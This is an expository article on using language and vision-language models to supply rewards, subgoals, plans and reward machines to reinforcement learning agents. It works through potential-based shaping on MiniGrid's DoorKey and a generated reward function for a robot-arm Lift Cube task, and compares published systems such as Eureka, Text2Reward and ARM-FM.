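# Using language models to supply rewards, subgoals and plans to reinforcement learning agents

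## Why rewards are hard to write and what a language model can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a simulated robot hand, a video game or a maze. At each step the agent observes the environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Nobody shows it the correct action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, to make the total reward as large as possible. Somebody therefore has to write the rewards, usually as a short program, and that is often harder than it looks. Since about 2022, researchers have given part of the work to foundation models, which are large pretrained models of language, or of images and language together. The foundation model supplies the reward, intermediate goals or a plan, but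 the agent still learns the behaviour for itself.

The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, write as a list of five items:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent maximises the expected value of the return, which is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

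### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a small task from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing agents. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the task's documentation page, the agent sees a patch of 7×7 tiles and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. The page marks drop as unused, since no solution needs it, but EnvPool, a library for running environments, lists it in the standard MiniGrid action set. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) if it reaches the goal and 0 if it fails.

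Success halfway through the allotted time gives a reward of 0.55. An agent that finds the key, opens the door and runs out of time one square short of the goal gets the same reward as an agent that only turns in place. This reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only when the whole task is done. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps.

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and random behaviour rarely completes DoorKey, because the agent has to get through three stages in order and their probabilities multiply. If it had a one in ten chance of getting through each stage after finishing the one before, it would see a reward in about one episode in a thousand. Until that episode, every return is zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for reinforcing a run that found the key more than one that did not.

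Grid size makes a large difference. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 3,000 episodes on DoorKey's own reward. On the 5×5 grid, the agents ended with a success rate of 99.8%, so they found enough early rewards by chance to learn from. On the 8×8 grid, they ended at 2.3%. With a hand-written reward that also credited intermediate steps, the same algorithm reached 100% on the 8×8 grid, which shows that it could learn the behaviour but had lacked feedback.

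Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it is easy to do badly. In one of the same experiments, a language model wrote a DoorKey reward that gave the agent 0.02 for every forward move. Fifty such moves add up to more reward than the agent can get for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. Getting high reward without doing what the designer wanted is called reward hacking.

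### The reward design problem

Once the training reward can differ from what the designer wants, the two need separate names. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, which describes a system that has a language model write reward programs, adapt a definition that Singh and co-workers published in 2010. It starts from a world M with states, actions and transitions but no reward. To this it adds a space of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A_M that turns a reward function R into a trained policy, and a task score F that rates any policy. The problem is to

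find the R that maximises F(A_M(R)).

In Eureka's version, all of these are code, and the input is a sentence describing the task. For DoorKey, F could be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. The designer can learn F only by querying it with a policy, so they must train an agent on a candidate reward before they can judge that reward properly.

The formula does not require R to resemble F. Sorg, Singh and Lewis explain in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. A PPO agent with 3,000 episodes on an 8×8 grid is limited in this way.

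In practice people mostly search for R by hand. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% called the results suboptimal. The survey, in an appendix to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), covered only 24 people, 22 of whom had used trial and error. The 89% seems to be a share of answers rather than of people. Respondents could tick several answers when asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and 31 of the 35 ticks were some form of yes. Four people answered no, so at most 20 of the 24, or 83%, had seen such behaviour. Seven had watched an agent exploit a loophole in the reward.

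A controlled study in the same paper is better evidence that rewards are hard to write. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. 53% of these reward functions failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the policy that earned the most reward was not the best policy for eating. For example, one participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made the best policy standing at the water and drinking forever.

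The usual cause was that participants rated how good each situation was in itself, as 83% of them did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over an episode, though the agent optimises only their sum. Shaping was also unnecessary, since the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants did it anyway.

Trial and error also fits a reward to the learner on which the designer tested it. The formula includes the learning algorithm A_M, so a reward that is good for one learner may be poor for another. Booth and colleagues scored 5,196 reward functions in their grid world under different settings of one simple algorithm. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order). One reward function earned a cumulative task score of 232,055 with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with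 another. These results come from a single toy domain, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One form of shaping cannot create loopholes of this kind. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) introduce it with the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip earns 1, and riding back and forth forever earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. The slides also cite a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

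The remedy is to charge for the way back what the way out paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that those slides present, assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the ordinary reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(F is the standard letter for both this shaping reward and Eureka's task score, but the two are unrelated.) In DoorKey, let Φ be 0.1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99.

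| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 |
| Carry it for one step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001 |
| Drop it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

If the agent picks up the key and drops it one step later, the discounted sum is 0.099 + 0.99 × (−0.1) = 0. With a plain bonus of 0.1 for every pickup, an agent that kept picking up and dropping the key for 100 steps would collect a discounted total of about 3.2, more than three times the maximum reward for reaching the goal.

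*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that when the discounted shaping rewards are summed over any episode of N steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another. In an endless task with bounded potentials, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows.

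Klassen's slides give the full proof, which takes two lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best value available after it:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

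Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than this kind of shaping, rescaling by a positive factor or shifting can make a worse policy optimal.

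When episodes end, the potential must also be zero in the final state. Otherwise the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) rewards the agent for stopping in a state with high potential. Grześ gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, entering the first gives 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, even though its original reward is 0. The condition also applies when a time limit ends the episode. A DoorKey agent holding the key must therefore lose its 0.1 whether it runs out of time or reaches the goal.

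A successful episode thus gains no net reward from shaping. Shaping helps because the 0.099 arrives at the moment of the pickup, so the learner can act on it long before it has seen the goal. How much this helps depends partly on the learner's initial value estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested the ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25×25 grid. The learner converged fast when its initial estimates were all zero, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they were all 1 or all −1.

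Müller and Kudenko also show that if the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give none and estimates start at zero, useful potentials lie between 0 and 1. If an open door has a potential of 2, the first step from there to the goal gets a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. The theorem still holds and enough training would correct the error, but the agent's first success lowers its estimate of the step that reached the goal. Potentials that rise too gradually also penalize progress, because with γ = 0.99, any step that raises a positive potential by less than about 1% gets a negative shaping reward.

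### What a pretrained model has and what it lacks

The theorem holds for every potential, including useless ones, and gives no method for finding a good one. Klassen's slides suggest approximating the optimal value of each state, which roughly means knowing how far along the task the agent is. Foundation models have much of this knowledge. Keys and doors appear often in a language model's training text, so the model can put the key before the door and the door before the goal without any practice at the task. It can also write this knowledge as a program. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 an environment's source code and a task description, and it wrote reward functions that ran. Where the environment provides only camera images, a vision-language model can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "an open door".

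None of this includes measurements of the particular environment. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, uses the term "grounding gap" for the distance between understanding a task and computing its reward. Its example is the instruction to keep an object stable, which is clear to any reader but could mean limiting the object's rotation, the contact force on it, its visible motion or some mixture of these. In DoorKey, the reward code has to test a named variable to determine whether the agent is holding the key. Wang and colleagues found generated rewards that mixed up MiniGrid's action numbers or read fields that its interface did not document.

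A plain description of the task also doesn't specify how large a reward should be. A language model can guess that picking up the key should earn a bonus, but whether 0.1 is a sensible size depends on the step limit, the discount factor and the learner's initial estimates, none of which are in the description. Even a designer who knows all three usually has to train an agent to find out whether the size is sensible.

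## Choosing what the model produces and how it is executed

A learning agent can receive a foundation model's knowledge of keys and doors in several forms. Some require a model call at every training step, while others require only a handful of calls in total. Some work only if the environment exposes its internal variables, and two involve no reward. The DoorKey task is small enough to write out in six forms.

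### DoorKey in six forms

The shortest output is a text plan, such as "go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, open it, go to the green square". Something then has to carry out each line, usually a library of skills, which are policies already trained for one short behaviour. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, works this way. Each line has to match an existing skill, and some test has to detect when that skill has finished.

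A language model can write a program that chooses the agent's actions. In DoorKey, such a program would move the agent towards the goal if the door is open, towards the door if it is closed and the agent holds the key, and towards the key otherwise. Given a path-finding routine, this program could solve DoorKey without any training. Voyager has a language model write programs of this kind for Minecraft.

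Reward code leaves the actions to the agent and computes only the number it learns from. Wang and colleagues have the model write a Python function with fixed inputs and outputs. A version that pays 0.1 for the first pickup of the key could look like this:

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    bonus = 0
    if info["carrying"] and not state.get("key_paid"):
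        bonus = 0.1
        state["key_paid"] = True
    return reward + bonus, state
```

The `state` dictionary persists between steps and is cleared between episodes, so the agent earns no extra reward for repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

The model can also compare two situations, such as an agent holding the key and an agent facing a wall, and pick the one closer to finishing the task. The designer then trains a small neural network, the reward model, to give the preferred situation the higher score. Motif does this with text descriptions of events, and RL-VLM-F does it with images.

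A fifth option is to have the model propose a goal phrase, such as "pick up the key", and let other software decide whether the agent has done it. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe one such system, ELLM, in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. A captioner turns each step into a sentence, such as "the agent picked up the yellow key". A second language model converts the goal phrase and the caption into vectors. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the similarity score as a reward.

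Finally, the model can write a reward machine, a finite automaton whose states are stages of the task. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write this one for DoorKey:

```
stage 0 -> stage 1   the agent holds the key             +0.2
stage 1 -> stage 0   the agent no longer holds the key   -0.2
stage 1 -> stage 2   the door is open                    +0.3
stage 2 -> stage 3   the agent is on the goal            +1.0
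```

A labelling function has to detect when these events occur. GPT-4o also wrote this function, as four short Python tests. The test for the key checks that the agent is carrying an object of type "key".

The table compares the basic version of each form.

| Form | Runs at every training step | Calls to the foundation model | Environment must expose | Memory of the episode | What a person can inspect | Still to be learned |
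|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text plan with skills | The current skill and a test for whether it has finished | One per task, or one per line of the plan | Named skills and their outcomes | Position in the plan | The plan, but not the inside of a skill | Nothing, unless a skill is missing |
| Program that acts | The program (no training needed) | One, plus repairs | State variables and commands | Whatever the program saves | The whole program | Nothing |
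| Reward code | The reward function | One per candidate reward | State variables | Only if the function can save values | The whole calculation | A policy |
| Distilled reward model | A small network | One per labelled comparison | Images or text descriptions | Only if the input includes earlier observations | The comparisons, but not the network's reasoning | A reward model and a policy |
| Goal phrase | A captioner and a similarity score | Up to one per step | Text descriptions of states and of steps | A list of goals already achieved | Goals, captions and scores | A policy, and the meaning of the goals if the agent receives them |
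| Reward machine | The labelling function and the automaton | A few before training | Variables or images that reveal the events | The current stage | Stages, rewards and event tests | A policy that handles every stage |

The column on what the environment must expose covers what the reward needs, which may be more than the agent sees. For example, the DoorKey agent sees only part of the grid, but the labelling function for the door searches all of it. *RDA* (2026), which describes a system for revising reward code, notes that simulator rewards are conventionally code over "privileged state", meaning variables that are available to the simulator but may not be available to the agent.

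This is harmless if the reward is needed only in training, because the trained policy can run without the reward code. The ARM-FM policy is harder to run without its labelling function, because it takes a description of the current stage as an input, and something has to track that stage. A robot trained this way in simulation would need another means of detecting the events in the real world.

### What the output computes and what stores it

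These systems can't be sorted cleanly by whether the model writes code, a reward function or an automaton, because those categories overlap. If a programmer saves the stage number in Wang and colleagues' `state` dictionary and adds four if-statements, the DoorKey reward machine becomes reward code that gives the same rewards. An ordinary reward function is also a reward machine with one stage, since the definition in *ARM-FM* allows the reward to depend on the stage, the state, the action and the next state. A reward machine is thus a reward function with memory, and its labelling function is often code, though it could also be a query to another foundation model.

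A description of a system is clearer if it separates what the model's output computes from how that output is stored. The output may compute an action, a number or the next stage, and it may be stored as text, a program, network weights or an automaton.

These choices can be combined freely. Eureka computes the reward with a program, and Motif computes it with a neural network. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method by Kwon and co-workers that uses a prompt as the reward function. The prompt gives GPT-3 a description of the desired behaviour and a summary of what the agent did, and GPT-3 returns a yes-or-no reward. Code as Reward, which *WATERFALL* (2026) lists among the methods that use vision-language models, converts such a model's feedback into executable code, so the reward comes from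 a model's judgement but is stored as a program.

Two reward models can output numbers on the same scale that mean different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods and separates what each one estimates from how the estimate is encoded and used. Suppose one model estimates the probability that DoorKey is finished and another estimates the share of the task completed, both as numbers between 0 and 1. An agent standing at the open door might get 0 from the first and 0.7 from the second, so only the second gives it a dense reward.

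A mistake in a program that picks actions shows up the first time anyone runs it, but a mistake in a reward can go unnoticed until an agent has trained on it for hours and found the loophole. The form in which the output is stored affects how easily a person can find the mistake beforehand. A reader can list every stage and transition of the DoorKey machine and look for a loop that earns reward. This is much harder in free-form Python, and network weights contain nothing comparable to read.

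### From artefact to reward

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, the August 2026 review, describes the process in two steps:

z = M(x, e, D)

r = C(z, e)

The foundation model M receives a task description x, information e about the environment, and any data D, such as recorded behaviour or feedback. It produces an artefact z, which may be a program, a set of preferences, a phrase or an automaton. A compilation step C turns z into a reward r that the environment can compute, and the agent trains on r.

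For reward code, C is small. Wang and colleagues load the reward function into a sandbox that permits only basic operations and run it on dummy inputs. If the function fails, they ask the model for a new version, up to three times. For preferences, C means training a network. For a goal phrase, C consists of the captioner, the text comparison and the threshold. For a reward machine, C consists of the labelling function and a few lines of software to track the stage.

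Grounding, which links "holding the key" to something measurable, therefore happens in different places. When the model writes reward code, it does the grounding itself by writing `info["carrying"]`, so a grounding error is visible in the code. When the model produces a goal phrase, the captioner does the grounding. "Pick up the key" may be a good goal, but if the captioner never mentions keys, the agent won't be rewarded for picking one up, and someone who reads only the model's output would miss the fault.

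The review excludes work in which the model only plans or chooses actions, because the model then contributes nothing to the reward. The two steps still apply if C produces behaviour instead of a reward. For example, C can compile a text plan into a sequence of skills. But if the library has no skill for opening a door, the designer has to train one, and training it requires a separate reward.

The designer also decides how much of the artefact the model may write. At one extreme, the model fills in only the numbers in a fixed template, such as the bonuses for the key and the door. Language to Rewards takes roughly this approach by mapping an instruction to the parameters of a reward. In the review's assessment, templates constrain the model well but may be unable to express a new kind of task, while free-form programs can express almost anything but are hard to verify. The review places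 reward machines and potential-based rewards between the two.

### What the published groupings leave out

Surveys mostly group these systems by the foundation model's role. Cao and colleagues use four roles: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. Schoepp and colleagues use three: agent, planner and reward. For systems in which a language model helps train an agent, *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, by Pternea, Singh and colleagues, uses categories based on what the model assists: reward shaping, goal generation or the policy.

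Cao and colleagues classify SayCan as a decision-maker because it generates candidate actions, while Schoepp and colleagues classify it as a planner because it proposes subgoals one at a time. Both are right, because each candidate is a skill that lasts many steps, so it is an action for the planner and a goal for the robot's controller.

Classifying methods by the language model's role reveals little about what computation or memory they need when they run. Cao and colleagues split reward designers into explicit ones, which write code, and implicit ones, which supply values. The implicit group includes methods that score every image with a large pretrained model and methods that use such a model only to label training data for a separate network. Schoepp and colleagues' category of reward models mixes the same two kinds of method. It also contains ELLM, although their overview table lists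 ELLM under both reward and planning. Reward machines do not clearly fit either scheme, because they track the stage as a plan does and also give rewards. Schoepp and colleagues acknowledge that some methods fit none of their roles.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) groups methods by when language takes effect: during task definition, while a model is reasoning, or during training. This grouping is closer to what a builder needs to know about model calls. However, it puts reward code at the definition stage, even though Eureka calls the language model again after each round of training.

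For a builder, the comparison table in the appendix to *ARM-FM* is the most practical of these, because it lists what each system assumes: predefined skills for SayCan, a code interface for Voyager, text captions for Motif, source code for Eureka and a model query at each state for ELLM. It is less informative about ARM-FM itself, whose assumption it gives as a "language specification". The paper's labelling functions read the grid, the agent's position and the object it carries, so in those experiments ARM-FM needed access to the environment's variables, much as Eureka does. The table also has no column for human effort, but a separate table shows that people had to correct the generated machines for two of the four MiniGrid tasks and for the robot tasks, though not for DoorKey.

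### Which form suits which task

The first thing to try is the sparse reward alone, because a generated reward can hurt an agent that is already learning without it. The sparse reward was enough for Wang and colleagues' agents on the 5×5 DoorKey grid, but their average success rate fell to 85.3% when they trained instead on reward code from a single model call. On LavaGap, a small grid with a dangerous obstacle, the same change lowered the rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

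If the agent can't learn from the sparse reward and the environment has readable state variables, reward code is the natural choice. It is exact, takes little compute and can be inspected. It works even when the agent sees only images, as long as training takes place in a simulator whose variables the code can read. If a working controller is also easy to write, as it is for DoorKey, a program that chooses the actions directly makes training unnecessary. Reinforcement learning is more useful where nobody can write the controller, as with a robot hand.

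If the reward must also be based on images alone, a vision-language model has to judge them. Asking it for comparisons seems safer than asking for raw scores. Cao and colleagues summarise robot manipulation experiments in which a reward model trained on a vision-language model's preferences led to better performance than using the vision-language model's scores directly.

The type of image matters too. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a text, to reward MiniGrid agents according to how closely images of the environment matched a description of the finished task. The agents made no progress on any task, including DoorKey. The researchers suspect that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and at interpreting abstract pictures such as MiniGrid's coloured shapes. Newer models may well do better, and scoring some images of success and failure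 before training is a quick way to check.

More recent evidence supports using visual judgements mainly to assess whole attempts. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked complete attempts well enough to select or filter them. Scores given during an attempt tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task, and no evaluator signalled that the decisive camera view was missing. An agent trained on such step-by-step scores may learn to appear to make progress without making any.

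Tasks that depend on order need memory. DoorKey needs less of it because the locked door already enforces the order. But if the task were to visit a red square and then a blue one, an agent standing on the blue square would look the same whether or not it had visited the red one first. A reward machine records which stage of the task the agent has reached, and reward code can do the same. The policy should normally receive the stage as well. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, it struggled with the reward machine's rewards alone but did well when it also received a description of the current stage.

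If the agent already has a library of reliable skills, a text plan is usually enough. A program is better if the task needs loops or conditions, such as trying each key until one fits. Goal phrases suit an agent that should explore sensibly before anyone has chosen its task. Du and colleagues built ELLM for this purpose.

A tight limit on model calls mainly rules out querying the model at every step. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran some DoorKey training for 10 million steps, so one query per step would have meant 10 million calls, or fewer if the system reused answers for repeated situations. Their reward machine took three rounds of drafting and criticism. If the labelling functions also took three, the total was 12 calls. Wang and colleagues used one to four calls for each run of reward design. A distilled reward model falls between these extremes, and the number of calls depends on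 how many comparisons it needs. Reward code can still require a lot of compute even when it takes few model calls, because each candidate reward may need its own training run.

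## Having a language model write the reward as code

Writing a reward as code takes few model calls, so most of the engineering goes into the prompt, the interface the function has to fit and the checks it has to pass before an agent trains on it. One example task is Lift Cube, in which a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and raises it by 0.2 metres. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes two rewards for this task written by GPT-4 and one written by a human expert.

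### One generation, step by step

The prompt must include a description of the environment and a sentence stating the task, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." Xie and colleagues write the description as an outline of Python classes with the inner code left out. One line gives the cube's half-width as 0.02, with the comment "in meters". Another lists a function, `check_grasp`, which returns whether the gripper is holding an object. Someone has to write this outline once for each environment. Ma and colleagues avoid this work by using a script to copy the part of the source code that computes the agent's observations.

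The prompt then fixes the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs). Xie and colleagues ask for `compute_dense_reward(self, action)`, which returns one number. Ma and colleagues ask for the total reward and a dictionary with the value of each component, such as distance or grasp. The learning algorithm uses only the total, but the dictionary later shows which component the agent's reward came from. Ma and colleagues also forbid input variables that the environment does not have.

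The system then tests the reward function in a sandbox like that of Wang and colleagues, where generated code cannot do things like open files. If the function crashes, the system sends the model the error message and asks for a new version.

Xie and colleagues examined 200 functions that GPT-4 had written without error feedback. Of the half written with a worked example in the prompt, 90% ran correctly, compared with 87% of the rest. The most common mistake was using an attribute that belongs to a different class of object, and a few functions used attributes that did not exist. Retrying reduced the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero. These figures are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

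A function can also run without errors and return a useless number. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking for undefined and infinite values, division by zero, and extreme magnitudes. The test inputs also have to reach every branch. If the cube is always on the table in the test, the lines that handle a cube in the gripper never run.

### A reward function line by line

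This illustrative reward for Lift Cube combines Xie and colleagues' variable names with Ma and colleagues' dictionary of components:

```python
1   def compute_dense_reward(self, action):
2       dist = np.linalg.norm(self.cubeA.pose.p - self.robot.ee_pose.p)
3       height = self.cubeA.pose.p[2] - self.cube_half_size
4       held = self.robot.check_grasp(self.cubeA)
5       reach_temp = 5.0
6       parts = {"reach": 1.0 * np.exp(-reach_temp * dist),
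7                "grasp": 0.25 * held,
8                "lift": 1.0 * held * height / 0.2,
9                "effort": -0.01 * np.sum(action ** 2)}
10      if height >= 0.2:
11          parts = {"success": 3.0}
12      return sum(parts.values()), parts
```

Line 2 computes the distance in metres from the hand to the cube. Line 3 computes how far the cube has risen. The position `p[2]` is the height of the cube's centre, so the code subtracts the half-width to get the height of its underside.

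Lines 5 and 6 turn the distance into a reward term between 0 and 1. The temperature, 5, sets how quickly the term falls as distance increases. The term is 0.22 at 30 cm and 0.61 at 10 cm, so the agent gains noticeably by approaching. With a temperature of 50, the values would be 0.0000003 and 0.007, and the agent would get almost no guidance until its hand was very close. If the simulator reported distance in millimetres instead of metres, the term would be zero at both distances.

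Line 7 adds a small bonus for a grasp. Line 8 rewards height only while the gripper holds the cube, so the agent gets no reward from this line for knocking the cube upwards. Line 9 penalizes violent movements. The action is seven numbers between −1 and 1, so this penalty never exceeds 0.07. On every step where the cube is high enough, lines 10 and 11 replace all the other terms with a success bonus of 3.

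The bonus must exceed the most reward the agent can get just short of success, which here is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. Suppose the model had given the reach term a weight of 5 instead of 1. The table omits the effort penalty and assumes the distance is zero while the hand holds the cube.

| Situation | Reward per step, reach weight 1 | Reward per step, reach weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand 30 cm from the cube | 0.22 | 1.12 |
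| Cube held on the table | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| Cube held 19 cm up | 2.20 | 6.20 |
| Cube 20 cm up | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With the larger weight, the agent loses more than half its reward by succeeding, so the best policy is to hold the cube just below the target height until the episode ends. The code runs without an error, and every term still looks reasonable on its own.

### Filling in a template

One way to prevent such mistakes is to let people write the reward terms and have the model choose only the settings. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, use rewards of the form

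R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each residual rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target. For the height of a robot's torso, the residual is h − ψ, where h is the current height and ψ the desired one. The function nᵢ converts the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero, and wᵢ is the weight on that penalty. People defined the residuals and set default weights that give the terms roughly similar magnitudes. The language model sets the targets and can switch a term off by giving it a weight of zero.

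GPT-4 writes the reward code in two prompted steps. It first fills in a form that describes the motion in plain words, with blanks for angles, heights and speeds. It then translates the completed form into code that calls a fixed set of functions. For example, one instruction tells a four-legged robot that it is early morning and that it should head towards the sun. The form offers four compass directions, and the right choice is east, which the code expresses as a heading of 0.

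Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a many-jointed hand. They generated ten responses per task and ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies, in which the model wrote programs that called ready-made movements. Without the form, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out a reward for the hand reaching the handle.

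In these experiments, a planner simulated possible movements and chose new actions at every step, so no agent learned anything. The results show that the model could specify useful rewards, but not that a reinforcement learning agent could learn from them.

### Writing the whole function

Xie and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the reward's variables, formulas and weights, then trained agents on it. They compared the generated rewards with expert-written ones on 17 manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld and ManiSkill2 benchmarks. On 13 tasks, agents trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than agents trained on the expert-written ones, in both final success rate and learning speed. The learning settings had been tuned for the expert-written rewards, so the comparison if anything favoured those.

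They also trained simulated walking robots on six behaviours for which no expert reward existed, such as a back flip. Success rates were between 94% and 100%, but the researchers judged success themselves by watching videos.

Some of the generated rewards draw heavily on expert code. In one setting, the prompt included expert code for the most similar other task. GPT-4's reward for Pick Cube in this setting gives 0.25 for a grasp and 2.25 for success, the same values as the expert's reward for Lift Cube. Its reward for Lift Cube uses the values 1 and 5 from the expert's Pick Cube reward. GPT-4 therefore seems to have copied the unusual weights in its Pick Cube reward, which Xie and colleagues cite as a sign that language models can tune such numbers.

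A person can correct the code by commenting on the trained agent's behaviour. In Stack Cube, the arm put one cube on another but did not let go. The comment "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B" led to a revised reward, and a second comment asked for denser feedback. When the initial reward was written with an example in the prompt, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Rewards written without an example improved less. The commenters saw only videos and learning curves, but they were the researchers, so the experiment does not show how well an ordinary user would correct the reward.

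### Templates or free code

Free-form code can express stages. To test whether stages matter, Xie and colleagues removed every if-statement from the experts' rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms, as in a template. The reduced rewards did about as well as GPT-4's free-form code on three easy tasks but failed on three harder ones. Templates can also lack the measurements a task needs. Xie and colleagues adapted Yu and colleagues' method for comparison, and their version treated each object as a single point, which is useless for pushing a swivel chair. This version worked on only two ManiSkill2 tasks.

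Ma and colleagues also found that templates did much worse than free code on tasks with many joints, even though they built the templates largely from the human experts' reward terms. The comparison is weaker evidence for free code than it seems, because each run of their own system tried 80 rewards over five rounds of revision, while each template run generated only 16, and the template terms all had equal weight.

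With a template, the model can still choose a bad target or omit a term, but it cannot misuse variables that the template hides from it. However, someone has to design a template for each type of robot, and Yu and colleagues' version could not express rewards that change over time. A template therefore makes most sense when one robot has to follow many similar instructions, while free code is usually better for a single task with several stages.

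*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) has the language model write the reward terms but sets their weights and thresholds by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. Mo reports that this gives better results than having the language model tune the numbers.

### What to put in the prompt and what to leave out

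Every variable in the prompt needs a type, a unit and a meaning. In Yu and colleagues' prompt, a positive sideways speed means left, and the robot's torso is about 0.3 metres high on four legs and 0.65 metres high when it stands upright. Wang and colleagues' fuller prompt for DoorKey describes all seven actions, the three channels of the observation and every field the reward function can use. The prompt should also include the length of an episode and whether success ends it, because both affect how large the success bonus must be. In Lift Cube, a bonus of 3 works if the agent collects it on every remaining step. If success ended the episode, the agent would collect the bonus only once and would earn more by holding the cube on the table.

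The environment's code is a convenient source for this information, but not everyone has it. *DrS* (2024), which describes a method for learning rewards from success signals on related tasks, lists source code and a pool of example rewards among Text2Reward's assumed inputs. This slightly overstates the requirements, since Text2Reward also works without examples and needs only an outline of the code. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, replace the code with a plain-language description of the system. They point out that code may be proprietary, or may not exist if the environment is the real world.

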